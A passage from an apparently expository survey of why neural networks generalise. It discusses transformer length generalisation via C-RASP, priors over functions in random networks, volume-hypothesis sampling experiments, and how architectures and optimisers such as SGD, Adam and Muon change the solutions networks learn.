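In each row, accuracy first reaches at least 95% at the predicted number of layers. The match is weaker for longer patterns. Ten layers should be enough for 12 blocks, but accuracy was only 62%. The logic shows that a solution exists, but training doesn't always find it.

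### Whether pretraining removes the limits

These experiments trained small transformers from scratch. Language models are pretrained on huge amounts of text, which might teach them ways around the limits. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra et al., 2025) tested this with copying and retrieval. In the retrieval tasks, a model has to find a given symbol in a string and return its neighbour. If the symbol occurs several times, there is a program for finding the neighbour of its first occurrence but not of its last, because the last-occurrence task includes the flip-flop task.

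They first gave the tasks as prompts to Llama and Qwen models with up to 70 billion parameters, which are older and weaker than today's best models. The results didn't match the theory. On strings of up to 50 symbols, the models copied repeated symbols almost perfectly, although this task has no program, and did badly at retrieval from the first occurrence, which has one. They were also better at returning the symbol to the right than the symbol to the left, although the theory treats the two directions alike. But the theory is about inputs longer than those in training, and 50 symbols is short for these models.

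The predicted difficulty with copying appeared in longer texts. When the models copied about 500 tokens of meaningless Latin, their errors almost always began after a token that was followed by different tokens in different places in the text. Looking up what followed such a token earlier isn't enough to determine what comes next.

Veitsman and colleagues then fine-tuned a pretrained GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters on each task, using inputs of up to 100 symbols, and tested it on inputs of 101 to 200. It remained perfect on all six tasks with programs and got worse on all four without. The difference between left and right largely disappeared. Pretraining had therefore changed which abilities were easy to elicit, but not which tasks the model could generalise on. This evidence comes from one fairly small model, and the researchers leave open how much the limits matter for models that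 already train on very long inputs.

### Plans and chains of thought

C-RASP assumes a fixed set of symbols, but longer problems often involve more objects. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (Sarrof, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces C\*-RASP, which can also check whether two symbols match without knowing in advance what they are. The paper proves a similar guarantee for inputs that grow in both length and vocabulary, and uses it to study when transformers can learn to check whether a plan achieves its goal.

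In one example from Sarrof and colleagues, actions add coloured balls to a bag or remove them. If a plan may add a colour only when it is absent and remove it only when it is present, a program can determine whether the colour is in the bag by comparing the numbers of additions and removals. If redundant actions are allowed, the answer depends on the last action involving that colour, as in the flip-flop task. They trained transformers on plans of up to 100 actions and tested them on plans of 101 to 200. Accuracy stayed high when redundant actions were forbidden and fell when they were allowed.

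The contrast was even sharper in a puzzle where pressing a light switches it and its neighbours on or off. When each light had a single "press" action, accuracy on longer plans was no better than chance, because checking a plan involves parity. When each press was split into separate actions, one for each on/off combination the lights could be in beforehand, the transformers generalised perfectly. The puzzle was the same in both cases, so how a task is described in the data can determine whether a transformer generalises.

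In principle, a transformer can simulate any computer if it writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) showed that the guarantee of length generalisation doesn't cover all of these computations. With a fixed set of symbols, chains of thought that C-RASP can express solve only problems in TC⁰, a class of highly parallel computations that transformers are already limited to without a chain of thought.

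Parity is in TC⁰, and transformers can generalise to longer inputs on it with a suitable chain of thought. The model alternates between writing "even" and "odd", starting with "even", until it has written one more word than there are 1s in the input. For 1101 it writes four words, and the last one, "odd", is the answer. Each step requires only comparing counts and looking at the previous word. Transformers trained on this format generalised to inputs twice the training length, while those trained on a more obvious format failed to generalise.

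To go beyond TC⁰, Kraus and colleagues gave each position its own label, from a set that grows with the input, and had the chain of thought record every change to a stored value. A program can then recover the current value by comparing counts of changes, as with the coloured balls. They proved that this format can simulate any computation, with a chain of thought whose length is proportional to the input length plus the running time. The format also improved generalisation in ordinary training, but they don't know how to make gradient descent find such solutions reliably.

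### C-RASP as a candidate for Mitchell's B

"The target has a C-RASP program" doesn't entail a label for any input longer than those in training, although it resembles "the target is one of the 973 rules", the assertion from which Mitchell could deduce a learner's predictions. "More a's than b's" has a program, and so does "more a's than b's, or more than 50 symbols", because a program can compare the length with a constant. The two rules agree on every string of up to 50 symbols but disagree on a string of 51 b's. In Huang and colleagues' theorem, the choice between them depends on R.

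Huang and colleagues chose R rather than deriving it from the training process. For linear regression, the Euclidean norm follows from the steps of gradient descent, but nobody has shown that training a transformer minimises R. Huang and colleagues note that standard initialisation tends to keep the positional term bounded in wide networks, which makes R more plausible. Their learner also sees every input up to a given length, which is far more data than experiments use. There are about 10¹⁵ strings of 50 a's and b's, and Yang, Veseli and colleagues used 10,000 strings for each language.

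The theorem also doesn't specify how large N₀ is. The learner would eventually get both rules in the example right, but we can't use the theorem to predict which one a transformer trained on strings of up to 50 symbols will follow. Sarrof and colleagues report that Izzo and co-authors have since derived bounds on the training length.

The predictions of failure have weaker support than the predictions of success. If no suitable Limit Transformer can compute a target, the idealised learner must fail once the test inputs are long enough compared with the training inputs, but it might still succeed on inputs twice as long as the training inputs. For parity, even eventual failure isn't certain. Parity has no program, but Huang and colleagues leave open whether Limit Transformers can do some tasks that have no program. Their argument about sending bits doesn't rule out parity, because the first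 person needs to send only one bit to indicate whether the first half has an odd number of 1s. The prediction that transformers with positional encodings will fail on parity therefore rests partly on experiments.

Despite these gaps, C-RASP can help us learn when to distrust the network, which the trivial versions of B couldn't. As with the conjunctive rules, we do this by comparing it with what we know about a task before training. If the task has a program and the training inputs are long enough, the idealised learner answers every longer input correctly, so the description is formal. If the task has no program, the theory predicts mistakes on long inputs, but not which inputs the network will get wrong or what it will answer.

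## Random networks and what gradient descent adds

C-RASP helps predict which tasks a transformer will generalise on, but not how likely a trained network is to compute one function that fits the training data rather than another. For small networks, researchers can estimate this by drawing parameters at random and recording which functions the resulting networks compute. Comparing the random networks that fit the data with trained ones then shows how much of the bias comes from gradient descent.

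### The prior over functions

The prior over functions, P(f), is the probability that a network with randomly drawn parameters computes the function f. We can work it out by hand for a network with two input bits, two weights and no hidden layer, which outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive and 0 otherwise. If we draw both weights from the same normal distribution centred on zero, the network computes one of six functions.

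| Function | Output on 00 | Output on 01 | Output on 10 | Output on 11 | P(f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| At least one 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| First bit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/8 |
| Second bit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/8 |
| Only 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/8 |
| Only 01 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 |

"Always 0" only requires both weights to be negative. "First bit" is half as likely because it requires w₁ to be positive, w₂ to be negative, and w₁ to be larger in magnitude. No weights produce the other ten functions of two bits.

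In this table, the number of inputs with output 1 is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, recall a proof that the same pattern holds for any number of bits. With seven bits, every count from 0 to 127 has probability 1/128. Only one function has a count of 0, so that function has probability 1/128, while the 1/128 for a count of 64 is divided among all the functions with that count.

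The prior over functions also gives a probability for each label on a new input, whereas Mitchell's definition required a proof of the label. Suppose the only training example is 10 with label 1. Three functions fit it, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The first and one of the others output 1 on the input 11, so a random network that fits the example outputs 1 there with probability (1/4 + 1/8)/(1/2) = 3/4. On 01, it outputs 1 with probability 1/2.

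### A hundred million random networks

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, the published version of the same work, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) estimated the prior for functions of seven bits. Seven bits give 128 possible inputs and 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions. The network had ten layers, with 40 units in each hidden layer, and used tanh, an S-shaped activation function that runs from −1 to 1. They drew its parameters from a normal distribution 100 million times and recorded which function the network computed each time.

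To measure how simple a function is, they listed its 128 output bits in the numerical order of the inputs and computed the Lempel-Ziv complexity of the resulting string. This measure is based on cutting the string into phrases from left to right, where each phrase copies as much as it can from earlier in the string and then adds one new bit. For example, 0101010101010101 has three phrases, 0, 1 and the rest, because everything after the second bit repeats what came before. The less regular string 0001101001000101 has six: 0, 001, 10, 100, 1000 and 101. Lempel-Ziv complexity stands in for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the string, because no algorithm can compute that length in general.

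The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially with its complexity K. Earlier work had found the same for ReLU networks, with an upper limit of the form

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK + b)

where a and b don't depend on the function. Even 100 million draws cover very little of the space. A function with a probability far below one in 100 million will usually not come up at all, so for most complex functions the exponential law is an extrapolation.

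### Why the bias has to be so strong

A mild preference for simple functions wouldn't help much, because complex functions are far more numerous. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. If each has a probability proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about as likely to compute a function of complexity 20 as one of complexity 100. If the probability falls only as 2^(−0.8K), the functions of complexity 100 are together 2¹⁶, or about 65,000, times as likely as those of complexity 20.

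Mingard and colleagues found that the bias toward simple functions almost exactly offset the greater number of complex ones when they drew the weights with a standard deviation of 1. Widening the distribution weakened the bias. In a tanh network with large weights, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and physicists call this regime chaotic. With a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but complex functions were so numerous that nearly all the random networks computed one. In the limit of infinite width, infinite depth and very large weights, the outputs on different inputs become independent coin tosses, so every function is equally likely and the bias disappears. The prior therefore depends on how we draw the parameters as well as on the architecture, although for ReLU networks the spread of the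 weights makes little difference.

They then trained both versions of the tanh network on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit each training set. A learner that picks one of these uniformly at random does no better than chance on the test inputs, as in the counting arguments behind the no-free-lunch theorem. On simple targets, the network with narrow weights made far fewer mistakes than the one with wide weights. The narrow-weight network typically learned functions simpler than the target, while the wide-weight network typically learned more complex ones. The difference shrank as the targets became more complex, and both networks did badly on very complex targets.

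In another test, they discarded every trained network whose function exceeded a complexity limit. Raising the limit above the target's complexity enlarged the hypothesis space but made little difference to the network with narrow weights, because it rarely learned complex functions. The uniform learner's error rose linearly with the limit, as Blumer and colleagues' formula suggests, because the logarithm of the number of available functions grows in proportion to the limit.

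The same pattern appeared on images. Networks with wider initial weights or more layers generalised worse on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. But widening the initial weights also changes where gradient descent starts, which can itself affect the result, as it does in diagonal linear networks, so worse test accuracy alone doesn't show that the prior is responsible.

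### Predicting trained networks from random ones

More direct evidence comes from using the prior to predict which functions training will find. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a function given the data is proportional to its prior probability times its likelihood. The likelihood is the probability of the labels if that function is the target. For a single training set with no label errors, it is 1 if the function fits all the examples and 0 if it doesn't. Averaged over random training sets of m examples, it is (1 − ε)ᵐ for a function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs. With 64 examples, a function that is wrong on 5% of inputs fits them all about 3.8% of the time, and one that is wrong on 10% does so about 0.12% of the time.

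Mingard and colleagues couldn't sum over 3 × 10³⁸ functions, so they grouped them by complexity:

P(K | data) ∝ P(K) × average of (1 − ε)ᵐ

For each K, they averaged over only the five functions closest to the target, since functions with more errors contribute exponentially less. The first factor depends only on the random networks, and the second only on the task.

They compared this prediction with networks trained by a variant of SGD, using 1,000 different starting points and training sets. For three targets and several sizes of training set, the prediction captured the main features of the distribution of complexities, for both narrow and wide weights. In a similar setting with squared error, an exact calculation is possible for infinitely wide networks, and its results were also close to those of SGD. This agreement makes it less likely that wide weights were harmful mainly because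 of their effect on the starting point.

The prediction is formal in that it assigns probabilities before training, but only to levels of complexity. Two functions of the same complexity can disagree on every unseen input. The prior would distinguish them, but nobody can estimate it for individual functions at this scale. For the image datasets, Mingard and colleagues couldn't calculate the likelihood either, so they could only note the resemblance.

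### Measuring bias in bits

The prior also gives the probability P(S) that a random network fits the whole training set S, which is the sum of P(f) over all the functions that fit. A high P(S) means that the network's bias suits the data. A bound that Mingard and colleagues use links this to the error ε on new inputs:

P(S) ≲ e^(−mε), or equivalently ε ≲ −ln P(S)/m

Suppose one random network in a million fits 100 examples. The bound then limits the error to about 14%. If every yes/no label were a coin toss, P(S) would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and the limit would be 69%, which is worse than guessing.

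We can express such probabilities in bits by taking −log₂, so one in eight is three bits. *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty* (Boopathy, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measures the inductive bias a task requires beyond its training data as −log₂ of the fraction of hypotheses fitting the training data that also generalise well. In the first example of three-bit inputs, eight functions fit the five labels and one of them is the target, so a learner that weights them equally needs three more bits. In the two-bit network above, with one example and the target "at least one 1", half the remaining probability is on the target, so it needs only one more bit. If generalising well means getting every test label right, the measure is how many more bits it takes to fit the training and test data together than to fit the training data alone.

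Boopathy, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*, estimated this number for real tasks. They compared two sets of hypotheses: functions drawn from a general-purpose kernel method, and nine-layer ReLU networks they trained from different random starting points.

| Task | Bits needed, kernel | Bits needed, neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing an inverted pendulum | 29 | 1.0 |
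| MNIST | 2,568 | 37.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,670 | 327.3 |
| Omniglot (learning characters from one example each) | 2,857 | 1,925.6 |

Neural networks have lower numbers because they already supply much of the bias that the tasks require. But 37.6 bits corresponds to one network in 200 billion, and nobody could train that many. Boopathy and colleagues therefore fitted a three-parameter curve to the test errors of the networks they had and extrapolated to the tail, so the exact figures depend heavily on the shape of the curve. The measure also depends on the starting set of hypotheses. Several published models, including AlexNet on CIFAR-10, scored zero bits because random members of the set did better.

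Like the VC dimension, a number of bits measures how strong a bias is, but not which functions it favours. Boopathy and colleagues trained their neural networks with gradient descent, so their figures for these networks combine the bias of the networks themselves with any bias that gradient descent adds.

### Simple by which measure?

Whether a function is simple depends on how we choose to describe functions. The Lempel-Ziv complexity of a function depends on the order in which we list the inputs. If we shuffled the list, the outputs of "is the first bit 1?" would change from 64 zeros followed by 64 ones to an irregular string, although the network and its prior would stay the same. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't fully solve the problem. Switching programming languages changes it by at most a constant, but for a string of only 128 bits that constant can be larger than the differences we want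 to measure.

Mingard and colleagues reply that the choice of complexity measure matters little in practice. For functions of a few bits, Lempel-Ziv complexity correlates well with the number of operations in a logical formula for the function, and with how densely its decision boundaries are packed. Other researchers found that transformers and LSTMs favour functions with low sensitivity, meaning that changing one input bit rarely changes the output, and that sensitivity correlates with the other measures. Nobody had compared the measures on image datasets, where Mingard and colleagues had to use a different one.

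A function can be simple by one of these measures and complex by another. Parity has a very short description but the highest possible sensitivity, because changing any bit changes the answer. Mingard and colleagues found that trained networks can do worse than chance on it. A learner that expects similar inputs to have the same label will be wrong about every pair of inputs that differ in one bit. A preference for low sensitivity therefore describes the bias better here than a preference for short descriptions, and is closer to the low-frequency preference of kernel methods.

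The prior favours functions that are simple in terms of the inputs the network receives, so which functions it favours also depends on how we encode those inputs. If we replaced each seven-bit input with another according to a fixed scrambling rule, a function that depended on one bit could become irregular in the new code, and would then be hard for the network to learn. The prior helps on real tasks only if people or sensors encode the inputs in a suitable way.

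### Guess and check

If random networks already favour simple functions, gradient descent may only be a fast way of finding a network that fits the training data. Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis in 2022, and *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) tests it. According to this hypothesis, among the parameter settings that fit the training data exactly, those that generalise well take up much more volume than those that generalise poorly. Gradient descent would then find one that generalises well because most of them do.

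Chiang and colleagues tested the idea with a method called guess and check, which draws all the parameters at random, keeps the network if it fits every training example, and otherwise draws again. The networks it keeps are a random sample of those that fit the training data, weighted by how likely each was to be drawn. The method is limited by the number of draws it needs. If networks computed random functions, fitting 16 yes/no labels would take about 65,000 draws, and fitting 32 would take about four billion.

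A fair comparison also has to account for the scale of the weights, which affects a classifier's loss but not its predicted labels. Chiang and colleagues therefore divided the outputs by a measure of the weights' size before computing the loss. Among networks with similar normalised loss, random and trained ones had similar test accuracy. The researchers concluded that the architecture was the main reason for good generalisation and the optimiser only a secondary one.

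Peleg and Hein traced this match to the starting point of SGD. They fitted 2,000 copies of LeNet, a small convolutional network, to 16 images of the digits 0 and 7.

| Method | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess and check | 82.8% |
| SGD, each initial weight uniform between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD, standard initialisation | 96.3% |

Chiang and colleagues had used the first of these two starting points for SGD. Its large weights make the network's outputs large, so the loss and its gradient are close to zero as soon as all 16 labels are right. Training then practically stops, with the decision boundary still close to some of the training examples. The standard method scales the initial weights to the size of each layer, so SGD keeps moving the boundary away from the examples after it has fitted them, much as in the maximum-margin theorem for linear classifiers. The scale doesn't affect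 guess and check, because it changes the size of the outputs but not the labels.

These figures show both sources of bias. Random networks that fit 16 examples are right about 83% of the time without any gradient descent, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Good training cuts the error from about 17% to under 4%. Mingard and colleagues distinguish why large networks generalise at all from how to make them generalise better, and say that their prior addresses only the first question. The two results are compatible on that reading, but the prior then leaves out a fourfold reduction in errors, which is a large effect.

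### Width and depth

Peleg and Hein also found that making the networks wider improved SGD but hardly affected guess and check, so they attributed the benefit of width to the optimiser. Making the networks deeper hurt both methods about equally, which suggests that the architecture is responsible. They don't claim that depth is harmful in general, and experience with larger networks suggests that it isn't.

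Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied the same two changes mathematically. Their learner, like the one in Gunasekar and colleagues' experiments, multiplies several weight matrices together to recover a low-rank matrix from weighted sums of its entries. They proved that guess and check gets worse as the weight matrices become wider, until it predicts no better than a random network that ignores the training data. Earlier theorems show that gradient descent can recover such low-rank matrices, and they call their result the first proof of a case in which guess and check is worse than gradient descent.

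A product of two random matrices shows why. Each entry of the product is a sum with one term for every hidden unit. As the number of units grows, the entries become more like independent normal variables, so the learner can infer nothing about the combinations of entries it hasn't measured from those it has. The random networks no longer favour low rank, while gradient descent from a small starting point still does. The theorem also covers some nonlinear activation functions, such as tanh, but not ReLU.

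Depth has the opposite effect in this model. Without activation functions, and with the product of the weight matrices scaled to a fixed size, guess and check improves with depth until it generalises perfectly. Each multiplication by another random matrix tends to stretch some directions more than others, so a long product is close to rank 1. Random deep networks therefore have much the same bias that gradient descent gives shallow ones. This conflicts with Peleg and Hein's result on depth, so we can't say in general whether depth makes random networks better or worse.

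### Estimating volumes without guessing

Guess and check discards almost every draw. Methods from statistical physics avoid this by moving through parameter space in small steps and estimating how much of it has a given training loss and test accuracy. The logarithm of that volume is called the entropy. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) applied such a method to a small network that separates points on a spiral. Among parameter settings with no training errors, those with the largest volume had very high test accuracy, and deeper networks did better.

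Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability*, extended the calculation to four tasks. At low training loss, the states with the largest volume generally did better on new data than those found by SGD and similar methods. This is the strongest experimental support for the volume hypothesis, since typical solutions generalized well without a special contribution from gradient descent. The advantage was larger in narrow networks, and in one task it disappeared when the network was wide enough.

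*The Grokked Illusion* (2026), a follow-up on modular arithmetic, also found that networks with equal test accuracy can respond differently to further training. All the networks had learned the original task and then memorised new, noisy data. Those sampled from high-entropy regions kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while those trained with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights, fell to about 75%.

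Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 training examples, while Yang and colleagues had used many more. Pakman and colleagues tested training sets of intermediate size, using networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1. Their smallest network had 75,958 weights, so it had 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ possible settings.

They used the Wang-Landau algorithm, which flips a few weights at a time and keeps a running estimate of how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. It always accepts a move to a combination with a lower estimate, but only sometimes accepts a move to one with a higher estimate. Each visit raises the estimate for the current combination, which makes the algorithm less likely to return. Once it visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates are roughly proportional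 to the true numbers of settings. Pakman and colleagues could then find the most common test accuracy among networks with no training errors and compare it with the test accuracy from gradient descent. The table shows results for their smallest network on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images.

| Dataset | Examples | Random network | Gradient descent | Gap in points | Ratio of error rates |
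|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture's bias becomes more important as the data grow. The accuracy gap between gradient descent and random networks shrinks in most of their comparisons, but it has to shrink as both approach 100%, so the ratio of error rates is also worth checking. By that measure, the advantage of gradient descent falls on Fashion-MNIST but rises on MNIST, where random networks make 1.7 times as many errors with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600. When each training step uses only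 part of the data, the ratio falls on MNIST too, from 1.6 to 1.4, mainly because this training does worse than training on all the data at once.

The trend has other exceptions, such as a deeper network on MNIST, where the gap grew from 8.3 points at 300 examples to 12.6 at 600. Training beat random sampling at every size, for every network and on both datasets, so the experiment doesn't reproduce Yang and colleagues' finding that typical solutions do better. The experiment makes their disagreement with Peleg and Hein less puzzling but doesn't settle it.

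Pakman and colleagues also argue that volume isn't a basic explanation. The volume of good solutions isn't a property of the network alone, because whether a network generalises well depends on the test data. The prior is a property of the network alone, and if it favours simple functions and the target is simple, good solutions will fill a large volume as a result.

### When random networks must generalise

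We can make this argument precise with Blumer and colleagues' formula. If a random network computes the target function with probability p, then among the networks that fit n random examples, those with an error of at most ε outnumber the rest once n is well above

(1/ε) ln(1/p)

Here 1/p replaces the number of hypotheses, so a huge network can behave like a small hypothesis space if p is not too small.

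Madhow and Wang proved that p is large enough when a small network can compute the target. Suppose the small network has w units per layer, and the large one has D layers of W units. We can reserve w units in each layer of the large network to reproduce the small one. The weights into these units must be close to particular values, which are zero for connections from unreserved units. The weights into the unreserved units can take any values, because nothing those units compute reaches the output. This constrains only about wWD of the roughly W²D weights. With w = 5, W = 100 and D = 5, that is about 2,500 out of more than 40,000.

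Each constrained weight reduces p by some factor, so ln(1/p) grows in proportion to wWD. Madhow and Wang's bound on the error of a random interpolating network is, apart from constants and logarithms,

wdWD/n

Earlier proofs of this kind needed weights that could take only finitely many values, because a continuous weight has zero probability of equaling a given value. Madhow and Wang instead let each weight vary within a small range and showed that the function barely changes. Small changes can add up from layer to layer in a deep network, so the range has to be narrower, which accounts for the factor d.

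The bound improves if a smaller network exists, even if nobody knows that network in advance or searches for it. The bound is therefore a good explanation of how a network with far more parameters than it needs can still generalise. But it grows with W, so it is useless for a network that is very wide compared with the number of examples. This is consistent with Alexander and colleagues' result that guess and check fails in very wide networks.

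The proof also allows for some wrong labels, which the network must reproduce. Madhow and Wang add a few units to the small network to produce a narrow spike at each wrong label, leaving the output almost unchanged elsewhere. If a fixed fraction of the labels is wrong, the bound on the error is roughly W times that fraction. For a network 100 units wide, the bound therefore guarantees nothing if even 1% of the labels are wrong. These are upper bounds on the error of random networks, so we can't use them to work out how much better gradient descent might do.

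### The limits of sampling

Sampling experiments are restricted to small problems. Guess and check reached 32 examples with two classes. The Wang-Landau estimates reached 600 examples with ten classes, but only for weights of +1 and −1 and networks of up to about 152,000 parameters. The longest run took 645 hours. To train networks with such weights, Pakman and colleagues had to adapt gradient descent, which normally changes weights by small amounts. The gap they measured may differ for ordinary weights.

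Most of these comparisons use average accuracy, which can hide differences between functions. A random network and a trained one could both classify 90% of new images correctly but make mistakes on different ones. To find out whether gradient descent reaches typical functions, we would have to compare the networks' outputs on each input, or at least compare some property of the functions, as Mingard and colleagues did with complexity.

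Extending the trend in Pakman and colleagues' results to larger datasets is also risky. Mingard and colleagues expect feature learning to be an important reason neural networks beat other methods on large datasets, and they think SGD probably makes feature learning possible. If they are right, the gap between random and trained networks could widen again well beyond 600 examples, where nobody can yet sample random networks that fit the training data.

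## Changing the architecture, the optimiser or the data one at a time

For larger networks, researchers rely on controlled experiments, in which they change the architecture, the training procedure or the data and keep the other two the same. The control is never perfect. For example, each optimiser works best at its own learning rate, so researchers usually tune the rate for each one and train for the same number of passes over the data with each.

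### Architectures on the same images

Convolutional networks suit photographs because they use the same weights across the image, and an object looks much the same wherever it appears. A fully connected network has separate weights for every pixel, so it has to learn from examples that an object looks similar in different positions. A vision transformer lies between the two. It cuts the image into patches, processes each patch with the same weights, and learns through attention which patches to combine.

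*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy et al., 2020) introduced the vision transformer. It was a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size when trained on ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. It matched or beat them after pretraining on 14 million to 300 million images. Bachmann and colleagues reported in 2023 that fully connected networks also catch up considerably with scale. A bias that suits images can therefore make up for a shortage of training images, and it matters less when they are plentiful.

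In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a convolutional network (ResNet-18) and a small vision transformer (ViT-S) on ImageNet, each with SGD, Adam and Muon. They then tested the networks on photographs corrupted by noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts. Muon had the best average on these images with both architectures, while SGD did better than Adam on the convolutional network but worse on the transformer. The same reversal between SGD and Adam appeared when they froze the networks and trained a linear classifier on top for new tasks, such as recognising flowers or cars.

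Ruan and colleagues link Muon's advantage to a higher effective rank, which measures roughly how many independent directions a network's internal values vary in. In the transformer, effective rank averaged 6.9 with Muon, 3.4 with SGD and 1.9 with Adam. This can't be the whole explanation, because Adam did better than SGD on the transformer despite its lower effective rank. The networks also had the same training budget but not the same training loss, so some of the differences may come from how well each optimiser fitted the data.

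### Activation functions and preferred complexity

Much smaller changes to an architecture can alter its bias. Multiplying the weight of a ReLU unit by ten makes its function ten times as tall but doesn't change its shape. If we replace the ReLU with a sine, the same change makes the function oscillate ten times as fast. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) examined networks with random weights and found that the preference for simple functions depends on components such as ReLUs. With other components, they could build networks that favour more complex functions.

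In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched for the activation function that best suits a given task. They replaced the fixed nonlinear functions in a small transformer with adjustable curves made of straight segments. They trained the weights on most of the training data and the curves on a held-out part. Several networks with different random weights shared the same curves, so the curves couldn't adapt to one particular network. They then froze the curves and trained new networks from scratch, either on the same task or on another.

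The search made a large difference on arithmetic and other algorithmic tasks. Networks with the new curves learned four-digit addition and nested modular arithmetic two to three times as fast as a standard transformer. On some tasks, a standard transformer's results varied widely between random seeds, and the new curves removed most of this variation. They also helped with copying strings longer than those in training, though they didn't solve the problem. The test strings had 16 to 20 symbols. The weights were trained on strings of up to 10 symbols and the curves on strings of up to 15, so the network got some information about longer strings through its architecture.

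The benefits rarely carried over to other algorithmic tasks, except between closely related ones such as addition with the digits in normal and reversed order. Many of the specialised networks did worse than a standard transformer on tasks they weren't designed for. On language, the gains were small but the curves transferred well. For a set of simple children's stories, accuracy at predicting the next token rose at 11 of 12 network sizes, usually by less than one percentage point. The gains were somewhat larger for computer code than for English.

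Standard transformers therefore seem close to a good design for language but far from a good one for arithmetic. A single architecture might still suit both, because Teney and colleagues optimised the curves for only one task at a time. They also worked with networks far smaller than current language models and acknowledge that the effects may vanish with more data.

### Optimisers that fit the same data differently

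Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that researchers should judge optimisers by the kind of solution they reach as well as their speed. Theory gives some reason to expect different solutions, since *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) extends the theorems on optimisers and their norms to a broad class of nonlinear networks. To see the difference in an experiment, we need to compare networks that fit the training data equally well.

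Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) built such a case in *To Use or not to Use Muon*. A network receives one of four numbers from one of seven input sources, each with its own code for the numbers, and must produce the right vector at one of seven outputs. All connections pass through a shared hidden layer. Training covers only 14 of the 49 pairings of input and output. The network can learn one common rule for the four numbers or memorise each pairing separately.

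SGD and a simplified form of Muon both fitted the 14 training pairings perfectly, but only the network trained with SGD also gave the right answers on the 35 pairings left out of training. Every pairing contributes to the gradient for a shared rule, so under SGD the shared rule grows faster than any rule for a single pairing. Growth from small weights compounds, so this early lead determines which rule the network learns. Muon removes the advantage by making all the nonzero singular values of a step equal.

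Dragutinović and colleagues found similar behaviour in a two-layer transformer trained on sequences that move around a circle of eight numbers. The training sequences used steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, and the test sequences used steps of −2, as in 8, 6, 4, 2. With SGD, the model did nearly as well on −2 as on the trained step of 2. With full Muon it did poorly on −2, and with Adam it also failed to learn the common pattern.

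SGD's preference for the simplest pattern can also be a disadvantage. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (*The Rich and the Simple*, 2025) trained a three-layer network with 50 inputs, each +1 or −1. The label followed a complicated rule involving eight inputs, but a ninth input also predicted it fairly well. They compared SGD and Adam at the lowest training loss that both reached. To find out what the hidden layers had learned, they refitted only the last layer, once to the complicated rule and once to the single input.

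| Measure | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 89.6% | 97.9% |
| Correlation with the complicated rule after refitting | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Correlation with the single input after refitting | 0.78 | 0.36 |

Average accuracy can hide such differences. In another experiment, Vasudeva and colleagues trained networks to classify points in a plane. Gradient descent learned a straight boundary between the classes, while Adam learned a bent one. At comparable training loss, the two networks' test accuracies differed by only 0.32 percentage points, although they classified whole regions of the plane differently.

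An optimiser's bias is harder to separate from its speed in language models. In experiments with three-billion-parameter models, *Nexus* (2026) found that Muon improved average accuracy on later tasks by 2.3 points over AdamW, but Muon also reached a lower pretraining loss. The paper attributes most of Muon's gain to the lower loss. Its own method, Nexus, did about as well as Muon on those tasks with almost the same pretraining loss as AdamW, which is better evidence of a difference in bias.

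### How long the starting point matters

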